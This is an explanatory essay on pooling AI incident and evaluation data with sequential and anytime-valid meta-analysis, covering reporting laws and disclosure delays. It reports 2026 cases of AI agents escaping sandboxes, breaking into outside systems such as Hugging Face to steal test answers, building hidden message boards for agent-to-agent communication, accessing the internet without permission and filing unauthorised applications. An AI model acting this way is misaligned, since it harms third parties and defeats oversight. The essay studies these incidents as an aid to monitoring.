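# Pooling AI safety incidents and evaluation results in real time: would anytime-valid meta-analysis warn earlier than periodic reports?

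## What is being compared: periodic reports and pooled interim analysis

AI developers record safety incidents, in which a system did harm or did something it had no permission to do, and run evaluations, which are planned tests of a model's capabilities or behaviour with countable results. A periodic report summarises these data for outsiders on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter or every year, and readers analyse each report on its own. In pooled interim analysis, a regulator or a consortium of developers combines data from several companies as they come in and keeps checking the total for signs that the risk has gone up. Medical researchers have combined unfinished clinical trials in this way. As far as public documents show, nobody does it for AI yet, so the claim that it would give earlier warnings rests partly on medicine, partly on mathematics and partly on conjecture.

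Suppose four developers each average four incidents a quarter, and then each sees seven in the same quarter, with no increase in the use of their systems. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate (the Poisson model), a developer that averages four will see seven or more by chance in about one quarter out of nine, so its safety team has no strong reason to act. But together the four developers have seen 28 incidents instead of the expected 16, and a total that high occurs by chance about once in 240 quarters, or 60 years.

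Probably none of the four safety teams would notice, since each sees only its own seven. Someone who read all four quarterly reports and added up the numbers would notice, but only after the last report came out. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, make the general point that no single actor can see all the signs of harm from AI systems, because some are with the developer, some with cloud providers and some with the companies that build on the models.

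On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later its competitor Anthropic began to review its own old test transcripts, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then described how a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, as Willison (2026) noted, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. The discovery depended on luck, since it was OpenAI's disclosure that prompted the review. Better statistics would not have helped, because there was nothing to count until somebody read the transcripts.

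### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, and a near miss is an incident without harm. Official usage is often narrower. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, whose definitions many governments borrow, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) reserve "AI incident" for events that led to harm and use "AI hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to it. Sidhu and colleagues found the same split in laws and public databases. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. This makes early warning harder, because a monitor that counts only harmful events has less data.

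It is unclear how many incidents Anthropic had. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, but these involved six runs, four of which hit the same organisation. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts once or several times as an open problem. If four runs go wrong for one shared reason, a test that treats them as independent will raise too many alarms.

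The 141,006 is the exposure, the amount of use or testing in which incidents could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur" in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Without it, a count of incidents is no guide to risk. Suppose a developer has 10 incidents in a million sessions one quarter and 20 in four million the next. Its count has doubled, but its rate has halved from 10 per million to 5. If a second developer has 10 incidents in both quarters but its use drops from a million sessions to half a million, its rate doubles from 10 per million to 20.

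When incident counts are large, it is easy to forget that they depend on the number of test runs. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Mills also reported that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. In one set of Anthropic's tests, which the model could not solve without escaping its sandbox (a closed test environment), it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a thousand runs would produce 15 attempts and a million would produce 15,000, with no change in the model's behaviour.

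Dividing by exposure can reverse a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The number rose by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from 4 to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. Such a rate is unreliable if the exposure estimate is poor, and all of these figures come from combining user numbers with OpenAI's published percentages, on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. When the researchers put rough uncertainties on their inputs, the probability that exposure had risen and harm per use had fallen was only 59%.

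Self-driving cars have a much better denominator, because California makes companies that test them report the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that counts of incidents from press reports were flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. The fall may be due to chance, since a trend that steep would turn up about 27% of the time if the rate had not changed.

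### Alarms, intervals and combined studies

A statistical test checks data against a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed. For one developer in the opening example, the null hypothesis is that the average is still four incidents a quarter. For all four together, it is that the risk has risen at none of them, which is called the global null. A false alarm is a warning when the risk has not risen, and its probability is called the type I error rate. A missed alarm is the absence of a warning when the risk has risen. With a fixed amount of data, reducing the chance of one increases the chance of the other. A developer that issues a warning at nine or more incidents has a false-alarm probability of about 2% a quarter. If its true average has risen from four to seven, it will miss the rise in a given quarter 73% of the time.

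A confidence interval uses the same reasoning to give the range of incident rates that the data do not rule out. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. Seven incidents give an interval for the quarterly average from 2.8 to 14.4, which includes the old average of four. Twenty-eight incidents give an interval from 18.6 to 40.5, which excludes the old total of 16.

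Adding up four developers' counts is a crude meta-analysis, a method that statistically combines the results of separate studies. In medicine, a meta-analysis usually gives more weight to more precise studies. It is often part of a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question using a stated search method. Such reviews go out of date, so some are maintained as living systematic reviews. Cochrane, a network that produces many of medicine's standard reviews, describes these in *Living systematic reviews* as "continually updated", which in practice means searching for new studies about every month. These reviews still rely mostly on studies that have already reported results. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2021) developed a method for combining trials that are still running, and the analysis can be repeated after every new observation.

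The analogy with AI is weak in one respect because an AI developer has no placebo group. In the vaccine trials that ter Schure and Grünwald use as examples, half of the participants got a placebo, so both groups were observed over the same weeks. The developer's "usual four" comes from the past, so anything else that has changed since then, including how hard people look for incidents, can be mistaken for a change in risk.

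### What counts as an earlier warning

The detection delay is the time from a real rise in risk to the warning. One system warns earlier than another if it has a shorter detection delay at the same false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates must match because a monitor that raised an alarm every week would never be more than a week late, but people would soon stop listening to it. Statisticians judge methods for detecting changes in a stream of data in the same way. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) treats few false alarms and short delay as competing objectives.

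Making false alarms rarer means taking longer to catch a real rise in risk, but the delay grows slowly. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the best possible delay grows like log(A)/D, where A is the average time to a false alarm and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how well each new piece of data separates the raised risk from the old one. Since log 400 is twice log 20, a monitor that averages 400 quarters between false alarms instead of 20 need only take about twice as long to catch a real rise. If four independent developers suffer the same rise, their combined D is four times that of one developer, which cuts the best possible delay to a quarter. These limits assume tidy data and a rise whose size is known in advance, so real monitors will do worse.

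A cleaner comparison gives both methods the same probability of any false alarm within a stated period, such as 5% in a year, and then compares their delays. Four quarterly reports, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A pooled monitor limited to 5% for the whole year works under a stricter rule, so comparing their delays directly would be unfair to the monitor. Matching the average time to a false alarm can also mislead. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) repeats an older warning that a long average can hide a substantial risk of an early false alarm.

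The warning delay starts when the risk rises, so it includes the time an incident takes to be recorded. For self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press reports, Abraham and colleagues put the mean reporting delay at 170 days. Checking the database every hour would not shorten that reporting delay.

### Three changes in one proposal

Pooled interim analysis differs from periodic reports in three ways. It combines data from several developers, examines them more often, and uses anytime-valid statistics, whose error guarantee holds no matter when or how often the data are analyzed. A regulator could adopt any one of these changes without the others, so the benefit of each should be assessed separately.

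The table shows the effect of pooling alone, using quarterly figures and textbook methods. As before, there are four developers, each with an average of four incidents a quarter. A rise means that the true average increases to seven. The probabilities are calculated from the Poisson model for a single quarter.

| Rule | False alarm if nothing has changed | Warning if the risk rises at all four | Warning if it rises at only one |
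|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each developer alone, alarm at 10 incidents | 3.2% | 52% | 19% |
| Add up all four, alarm at 24 incidents | 3.7% | 80% | 15% |

The separate rule uses a threshold of 10 because four developers create four chances of a false alarm. With a threshold of nine incidents each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 8%. Ter Schure and Grünwald warn of this problem in medicine, where researchers run many trials on the same question and people react to the first positive result. When false alarm rates are about the same, pooling is much better than the separate rule at detecting a rise shared by all four developers, but slightly worse at detecting a rise at one, because the three unaffected developers dilute it. The value of pooling for AI therefore depends on how often different developers' systems fail for the same reasons. In *The California Report on Frontier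 AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect aggregated incident data to reveal weaknesses shared by several systems. That is plausible, but they give no count of such cases.

Analyzing the data more often shortens the wait between a rise in incidents and the next analysis. If a rise begins at a random time, the end of the quarter is on average six or seven weeks away, and writing the report adds further delay. With monthly analyses, the average wait is about two weeks. A single developer can get this benefit without sharing any data. The benefit is smaller when incidents are rare. At four incidents a quarter, most weeks have none, so a weekly analysis would usually use the same data as the week before.

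Anytime-valid statistics keep frequent looks at the data from increasing false alarms, but they don't add data or shorten the wait for it. On any given day, an ordinary method can give a more precise estimate, provided that nobody wants to look again later. For a trial of CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine, ter Schure and Grünwald calculated an ordinary confidence interval for efficacy of 25.3% to 57.1%, and their anytime-valid interval from the same trial was wider. An older technique, group sequential analysis, also allows repeated looks, as long as the planners limit them in advance and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among them.

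Ter Schure and Grünwald argue that combining trials at interim stages finds effects earlier, but they illustrate this with a demonstration dashboard of fake data, and they do not separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of looking early. Separating the two requires comparing continuous pooled monitoring with several alternatives. Compared with four separate quarterly reports, it benefits from both pooling and earlier looks. Compared with a quarterly meta-analysis of the same four reports, its only advantage is looking sooner. Compared with monthly pooled looks on a group sequential plan, its remaining advantage is that it can look between the planned dates and continue after the last one.

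## What AI developers report today, to whom and how soon

A pooled monitor would have to use the data developers already share, unless a regulator required them to share more. The table lists the main ways outsiders learn about incidents and evaluation results. The last column shows whether a report includes exposure.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
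| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | State Department of Financial Services | Not required |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | Not required |
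| White House demand of October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Not specified |
| US federal guidance on training and testing | A "control incident" or near miss | Voluntary | Three federal agencies | Not specified |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A vulnerability, threat or dangerous capability | Voluntary | Member companies | Not specified |
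| Developers' own incident pages | The developer's decision | None | Public | Sometimes |
| System cards | Usually the release of a model | None | Public | Usually, as a number of test tasks |
| Public incident databases | Press coverage | None | Public | No |

### Legal deadlines and what falls below them

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will introduce a 72-hour deadline at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) compared the three laws in *AI Goes Off Script* and found that they use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident. No AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition, so a shorter deadline may not produce more reports.

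In July 2026, in the year's best-known breakout, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers a short list of events outside evaluations, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. So if the state has no reports on file, a statistician can't tell whether no serious incidents occurred or companies failed to report them.

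Outsiders will not see the individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information", according to the law's text on CounselStack. The state's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, names the legislature as the recipient. An incident that a developer reports in mid-January 2027 would therefore first appear in the report due in January 2028. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers will not learn which models were involved. New York's new AI office will also publish yearly reports on AI safety risks, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. If both states anonymise their summaries, anyone who combines them will not be able to tell whether the same incident appears in both.

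Large developers must report to California more often on catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must send a summary of any assessment they make of this risk every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries are judgements about risk, so they can't be added up across companies.

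*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how incident reports are sorted is one of the choices that will affect how well the law works. The Hugging Face case supports this argument, since California's reporting rule produced no evidence about the case, and the public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let outside investigators in.

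In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can comply, the deadline depends on the severity of the incident. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the company had to report it. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition arguably excludes the break-in, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no violation of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If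 We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, but the White House began to demand reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but the statement did not mention any penalty for failing to do so (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for flagging incidents to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

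The next day three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the limits its operator had set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An event caused mainly by an attacker's instructions is not a control incident. These definitions suit a monitor much better than the state ones, because an agent that crosses a boundary counts whether or not anyone gets hurt.

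### What companies share by choice

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
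- threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy.

Only member companies receive the information, and the agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety. A break-in by an agent might come up as a capability of concern, but members would then learn what the model can do, while a monitor needs to know how often models do it and out of how many runs. In a later issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools and warns against confusing them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear, so it is also hard to say how much members share. Still, the agreement shows that competitors can arrange to exchange safety data, though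 it took them about a year of work with technical experts and lawyers.

Developers also publish incidents on their own websites. Anthropic did so in July, September and October 2026, and now promises a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Until such criteria exist, the company alone decides. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in May, but the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known for weeks (Nolan, 2026). According to Fischer and Presta, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, nearly two months later.

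Evaluation results mostly reach the public in system cards, the documents that developers normally publish about a model when they release it. These results are easier to pool than incidents in one way, because a test has a known number of tasks. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, has 898 tasks. But the model behind most of that attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and one of the Claude models that broke into real companies was also an internal prototype. A monitor that relied on system cards would probably have missed both.

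System cards also cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in these break-ins. It afterwards simulated one of the break-ins. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. A monitor could use figures like these, but Anthropic had them only after the real incidents.

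Public databases depend on the press. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects incidents from news sources "in real time", according to the AI Incident Database, so it can record an incident only after a news outlet reports it. Agents broke into the German wiki in May, but a database built on news could not have linked the break-in to OpenAI until September.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

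Seven cases have enough public dates to show where the delays occurred. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the Australian dates come from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The rest come from Anthropic's own reports, Curi and colleagues, and Hoefer. The last column gives a range where only the month of an event is known.

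| What happened in 2026 | Date of event | Developer found it | Developer told the victim or the public | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 3 to 4 months |
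| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | By September | Up to 9 months |
| A Claude model filed one visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 4 to 5 months |
| It filed 19 more | August | Late September | 8 October | 5 to 10 weeks |
| A Claude model sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 2 to 3 months |

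As far as these dates show, the developer took longer to find each incident than to tell someone about it. This matters for the new laws because their deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or determines that one occurred. If OpenAI had followed a 72-hour rule in the Medicare case, it would have told the Australian agency by 15 August, cutting the 83 days by 26. The same rule would have saved no time in Anthropic's April incident, because Anthropic took no more than three days after finding the break-ins to notify the two organisations it could reach.

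Finding incidents was slow because the companies were searching old records. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the January incident because the company did not realise that another set of runs had also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. For incidents like these, reading transcripts continuously would do more for early warning than shortening legal deadlines.

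The Medicare case also shows that warnings can be delayed after a developer reports an incident. OpenAI emailed its notice to an inbox that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings without waiting for its internal investigation to finish. That would have been faster, but early findings are more likely to need correction.

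The ten-day lag for Hugging Face is the shortest in the table, but it leaves out the two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents in a software store inside OpenAI's network, and agents later turned the store into a message board. On 26 May an agent got onto the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such activity in late May. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. Three days later agents had rebuilt the board.

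Under the federal guidance of October, the agent's unauthorised internet access on 26 May would probably have counted as a control incident, or at least as a near miss. Had OpenAI reported it then, outsiders would have known eight weeks earlier. Whether a pooled monitor would have raised an alarm depends on whether other developers were seeing the same thing and how often such events had happened before.

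### What a pool would still need

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI proposed changes to the state and EU rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
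4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would help a monitor most, because nearly all the incidents in the table above happened during training or testing. The fourth would help it assign incidents to the right developer. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but the public did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward on the 21st. But GovAI's list is about learning from individual failures, and a developer could follow all of it without giving anyone the figures needed to calculate a rate.

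Pooling needs a common definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, would not count as an incident under California's rules but would under the federal guidance, and lawyers disagree about whether it would under EU law. If each developer reports what its local law requires, differences between their totals will partly reflect differences between the laws.

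Exposure is even harder to measure. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. After the wider search, it had four in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The rate fell about 2,500-fold because the wider search added huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of tests and training, where a break-in was much less likely. A consortium would need to agree on one denominator, such as cybersecurity test runs with internet access. Even that would not have been enough here, because Anthropic did not know at first which of its runs had access. OpenAI's "billions" of runs may not be the same unit as Anthropic's transcripts, which include the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task).

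Nobody today receives reports from all the developers. OpenAI reported its incidents to Hugging Face, Brussels and an Australian inbox, while Anthropic reported its own to the affected organisations, the State Department and the White House. The Frontier Model Forum connects companies with each other but not with regulators. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's office may approve federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative to its own, which could reduce the number of separate standards in the United States. The White House process is the most plausible shared recipient there, since it is meant to cover all AI companies. To support a monitor, it would have to collect exposure as well as incidents, even in quarters when a company has no incidents to report.

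## Why repeated updating breaks an ordinary meta-analysis

Suppose the White House or some other body did receive comparable incident counts and exposure data from every developer. Its analysts would want to recalculate the pooled rate whenever new data arrived. If they used an ordinary meta-analysis and raised an alarm at the first statistically significant result, they would raise more false alarms than they intended, and the problem would get worse the more often they looked.

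An ordinary test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the risk has not changed, an analyst who raises an alarm when p is below 5% has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a single look, and every further look adds another chance of one. The table shows how the overall chance of a false alarm grows with repeated looks. The figures come from a standard calculation for a two-sided test, with normally distributed data and equal amounts of new data between looks.

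| Number of looks | False alarm if analysts retest the running total | False alarm if each look uses only the new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 53% | Almost 100% |

Retesting a running total is less likely to raise a false alarm than testing the same number of separate reports, because consecutive totals share most of their data. If last week's total was unremarkable, this week's probably is too. But a pooled monitor would run many more tests. With weekly tests, it would have about a 32% chance of a false alarm within a year, compared with 19% for four separate quarterly reports.

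With unlimited looks, a false alarm becomes certain. Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds (2011), in *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis*, credit this observation to earlier work by Berkey and colleagues. Once the data have grown a hundredfold since an early look, the early data make up only 1% of the total, and the correlation between the old test result and the new one is only 0.1. The new look therefore has an almost independent 5% chance of a false alarm. Each further hundredfold increase adds another nearly independent chance. The figures in the middle column rise slowly because each such chance requires so much more data. No real monitor runs forever, so an error rate of 20% or 30% is the more practical worry.

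Confidence intervals have the same problem. Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, point out that with enough updates the true effect will eventually fall outside an ordinary 95% interval. A later interval may not even overlap an earlier one, in which case at least one of them must be wrong.

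### When earlier results decide what gets studied

The table assumes that earlier results don't affect whether new data arrive. In practice, researchers use earlier results to decide what to study next. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (Ter Schure and Grünwald, 2019) uses the term accumulation bias for the distortion that arises when earlier results influence which studies are run or the timing of the meta-analysis.

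Ter Schure and Grünwald's main example shows an upward bias. Suppose researchers run one trial each of 1,000 treatments that do nothing. At the 5% level, about 25 trials will seem to show a benefit, 25 will seem to show harm and 950 will be unclear. Suppose the researchers also follow up every apparent benefit, no apparent harms and 10% of the unclear results. That makes 25 + 95 = 120 second trials. About one in five of the resulting pairs starts with a false positive, compared with one in 40 of all first trials. An ordinary meta-analysis of such a pair at the 5% level gives a false positive 10% of the time. If researchers then become less willing to follow up unclear results, the false-positive rate reaches 23% for series of three trials and 53% for series of five. Ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme follow-up rates to make the effect easy to see, so these figures are not estimates for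 real medicine.

The bias can also go downward. Ter Schure and colleagues describe a field in which researchers stop after two trials if the results agree, and otherwise run a third trial and a meta-analysis. Suppose the treatment works and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting this. Out of 100 pairs of trials, about 64 will have two positive results, 4 will have two negative results and 32 will have one of each. Only those 32 pairs lead to a meta-analysis. On average, 60% of the trials in these meta-analyses are positive, instead of 80%, so the treatment looks weaker than it is.

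Accumulation bias differs from publication bias, in which researchers carry out a study but don't publish it because the result is disappointing. With accumulation bias, the missing studies never took place. Each study that did take place is a fair sample, and the distortion appears only in the series as a whole. Accumulation bias is more manageable because a suitable statistical test can allow for it, though no such test can make up for hidden results.

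Ordinary tests are hard to correct, though. In the 1,000-treatment example, the follow-up rule raises the average result, but that alone would increase the error rate for pairs of trials only from 5% to 6%. The rest of the increase to 10% comes from changes in the spread and shape of the results, so subtracting the average bias would not be enough. An exact correction would require knowing exactly how people decided whether to continue, and ter Schure and Grünwald argue that nobody can ever fully know this.

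The published examples come from medicine, but AI developers also have good reasons to keep testing a behaviour after a worrying result and to stop after a reassuring one. Anthropic, for instance, simulated one of its models' break-ins only after the real ones were discovered.

Suppose a developer has many models that all misbehave in 2% of test runs. It tests each model in 100 runs and adds another 100 only if it sees misbehaviour in three or more. About a third of the models get the second batch. On average, the models with two batches appear to misbehave in 2.8% of runs, and those with one batch in only 1.2%. Pooling only the models with two batches therefore overestimates the risk, while giving every model equal weight produces an estimate of 1.7%, which is too low. Dividing the total number of runs with misbehaviour by the total number of runs gives 2% over many models, which is a good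 reason to collect the reassuring results as well. Even then, an ordinary test isn't valid, because its threshold assumes that earlier results didn't affect the number of runs.

The timing of the analysis can also cause problems. Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July 2026 because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in. If a regulator had pooled the two companies' incidents that week for the same reason, the timing of its test would have depended on an alarming result. Running the analysis on a fixed timetable avoids this, at least as long as nobody orders an extra one after a scandal.

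### Dividing the false-alarm probability in advance

Clinical trials usually correct for repeated looks at the data with group sequential analysis, which divides the total false-alarm probability, called alpha, among the planned looks. Statisticians call this division alpha spending.

Suppose a consortium plans to test its pooled data at the end of June and again at the end of December, and expects the same amount of data in each half of the year. Testing at 5% both times would give an 8% chance of a false alarm. To keep the total at 5%, the consortium can allot half of it to each test. In June it raises an alarm only if p is below 2.5%. In December the threshold is about 3.4%. It can be higher than 2.5% because in some of the cases where December's p-value falls below 3.4% by chance, the alarm has already gone off in June. These cases have a probability of about 0.9%, which leaves 2.5% for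 new false alarms.

The consortium could also set a stricter threshold in June and a looser one in December. According to Cochrane, the most popular way to do this was developed by the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming. With two looks, its thresholds are about 0.5% in June and 4.8% in December. This makes the final test almost as sensitive as it would be without the June look, but it can delay a warning. If the risk has risen and June's p-value is 1%, the half-and-half plan warns in June, while the O'Brien-Fleming plan can't warn until December. A looser early threshold may be better for a monitor meant to warn early.

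Both plans require the consortium to decide in advance how to spend alpha and the maximum amount of data it will analyse. The dates can be flexible, since a spending plan can tie the threshold at each look to the fraction of the planned data that has arrived, but calculating that fraction requires a planned total. Once the alpha is spent, the analysts have to stop. For the CureVac vaccine trial, for example, the planners lowered the final test's significance level from 2.5% to 2.281% on each side to allow for two interim looks. The result fell short, and ter Schure and Grünwald note that a trial in this position cannot add more participants and test again without exceeding its permitted error.

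It is hard to see what the planned total would be for AI, because nobody knows how many models developers will release in the next three years, how many new developers will appear or how much people will use their systems. If usage grows faster than expected, the pool could reach its maximum and use up its alpha just when new models are arriving. Differences between developers could also make the planned total harder to reach. Cochrane warns that when new studies vary much more than the old ones, the confidence interval for the average effect can widen as data come in. The pool could then be further from its planned amount of information after an update than before.

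A regulator could get round this by starting again with a new 5% false-alarm limit every January. This would be simple and probably good enough for some purposes, but over ten years it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Each restart would also discard the evidence gathered so far, so if the risk rose in November, only two months of evidence could build up before the count went back to zero. Anytime-valid methods, which measure evidence with e-values, need no maximum.

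Protection against false alarms also delays the detection of real effects. Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical methods for updating meta-analyses*, reanalysed 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding peptic ulcers as if someone had updated the meta-analysis after every trial. An ordinary test was significant after four trials. Two methods that require an assumed effect size and a maximum amount of data took 10 and 11 trials to reach a firm conclusion. Two others, which control only false positives and require neither input, took 16 or 17. The full set of trials suggests that the treatment halves the risk, so the ordinary test reached the right conclusion much earlier in this case. One example can't show how often that happens, but it shows that a valid pooled monitor could be slower than one that simply repeats an ordinary test.

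### The case for not adjusting at all

Medical reviewers disagree about whether to correct for repeated updates. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* recommends that reviewers always interpret a meta-analysis alongside a sequential analysis. Simmonds and colleagues think it depends on the review's purpose. If a living review only summarises the current evidence, ordinary methods should be enough, as long as readers know that the results may change. If people will use the review to make decisions, reviewers should consider a correction, although one or two updates inflate the false-positive rate only modestly.

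Cochrane discourages sequential methods in most of its reviews and rules them out for the main analysis. Schmid and Chandler's *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?* sets out the expert panel advice behind this policy. The panel wanted reviewers to estimate an effect's size and uncertainty without sorting results into significant and non-significant. On this view, an estimate should depend only on the evidence available at the time, and it would be odd if two reviewers with identical data published different intervals because one of them planned to update next month. The panel also pointed out that reviewers can't keep to a stopping rule because they usually don't control which trials take place, and that different readers will use the same review for different decisions.

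This argument works well for a public dashboard of incident rates. If a regulator publishes an estimate every month and attaches no action to any particular value, an ordinary interval describes that month's data reasonably well, provided that earlier results haven't determined what data exist. The argument is much weaker for an alarm. A monitor that warns the first time its interval excludes the old rate makes a yes-or-no decision at every update, so its false-alarm rate depends on all the updates together, even if the result is called an estimate. The panel's point about control does apply fully to AI, but it is a stronger objection to alpha spending than to correction in general.

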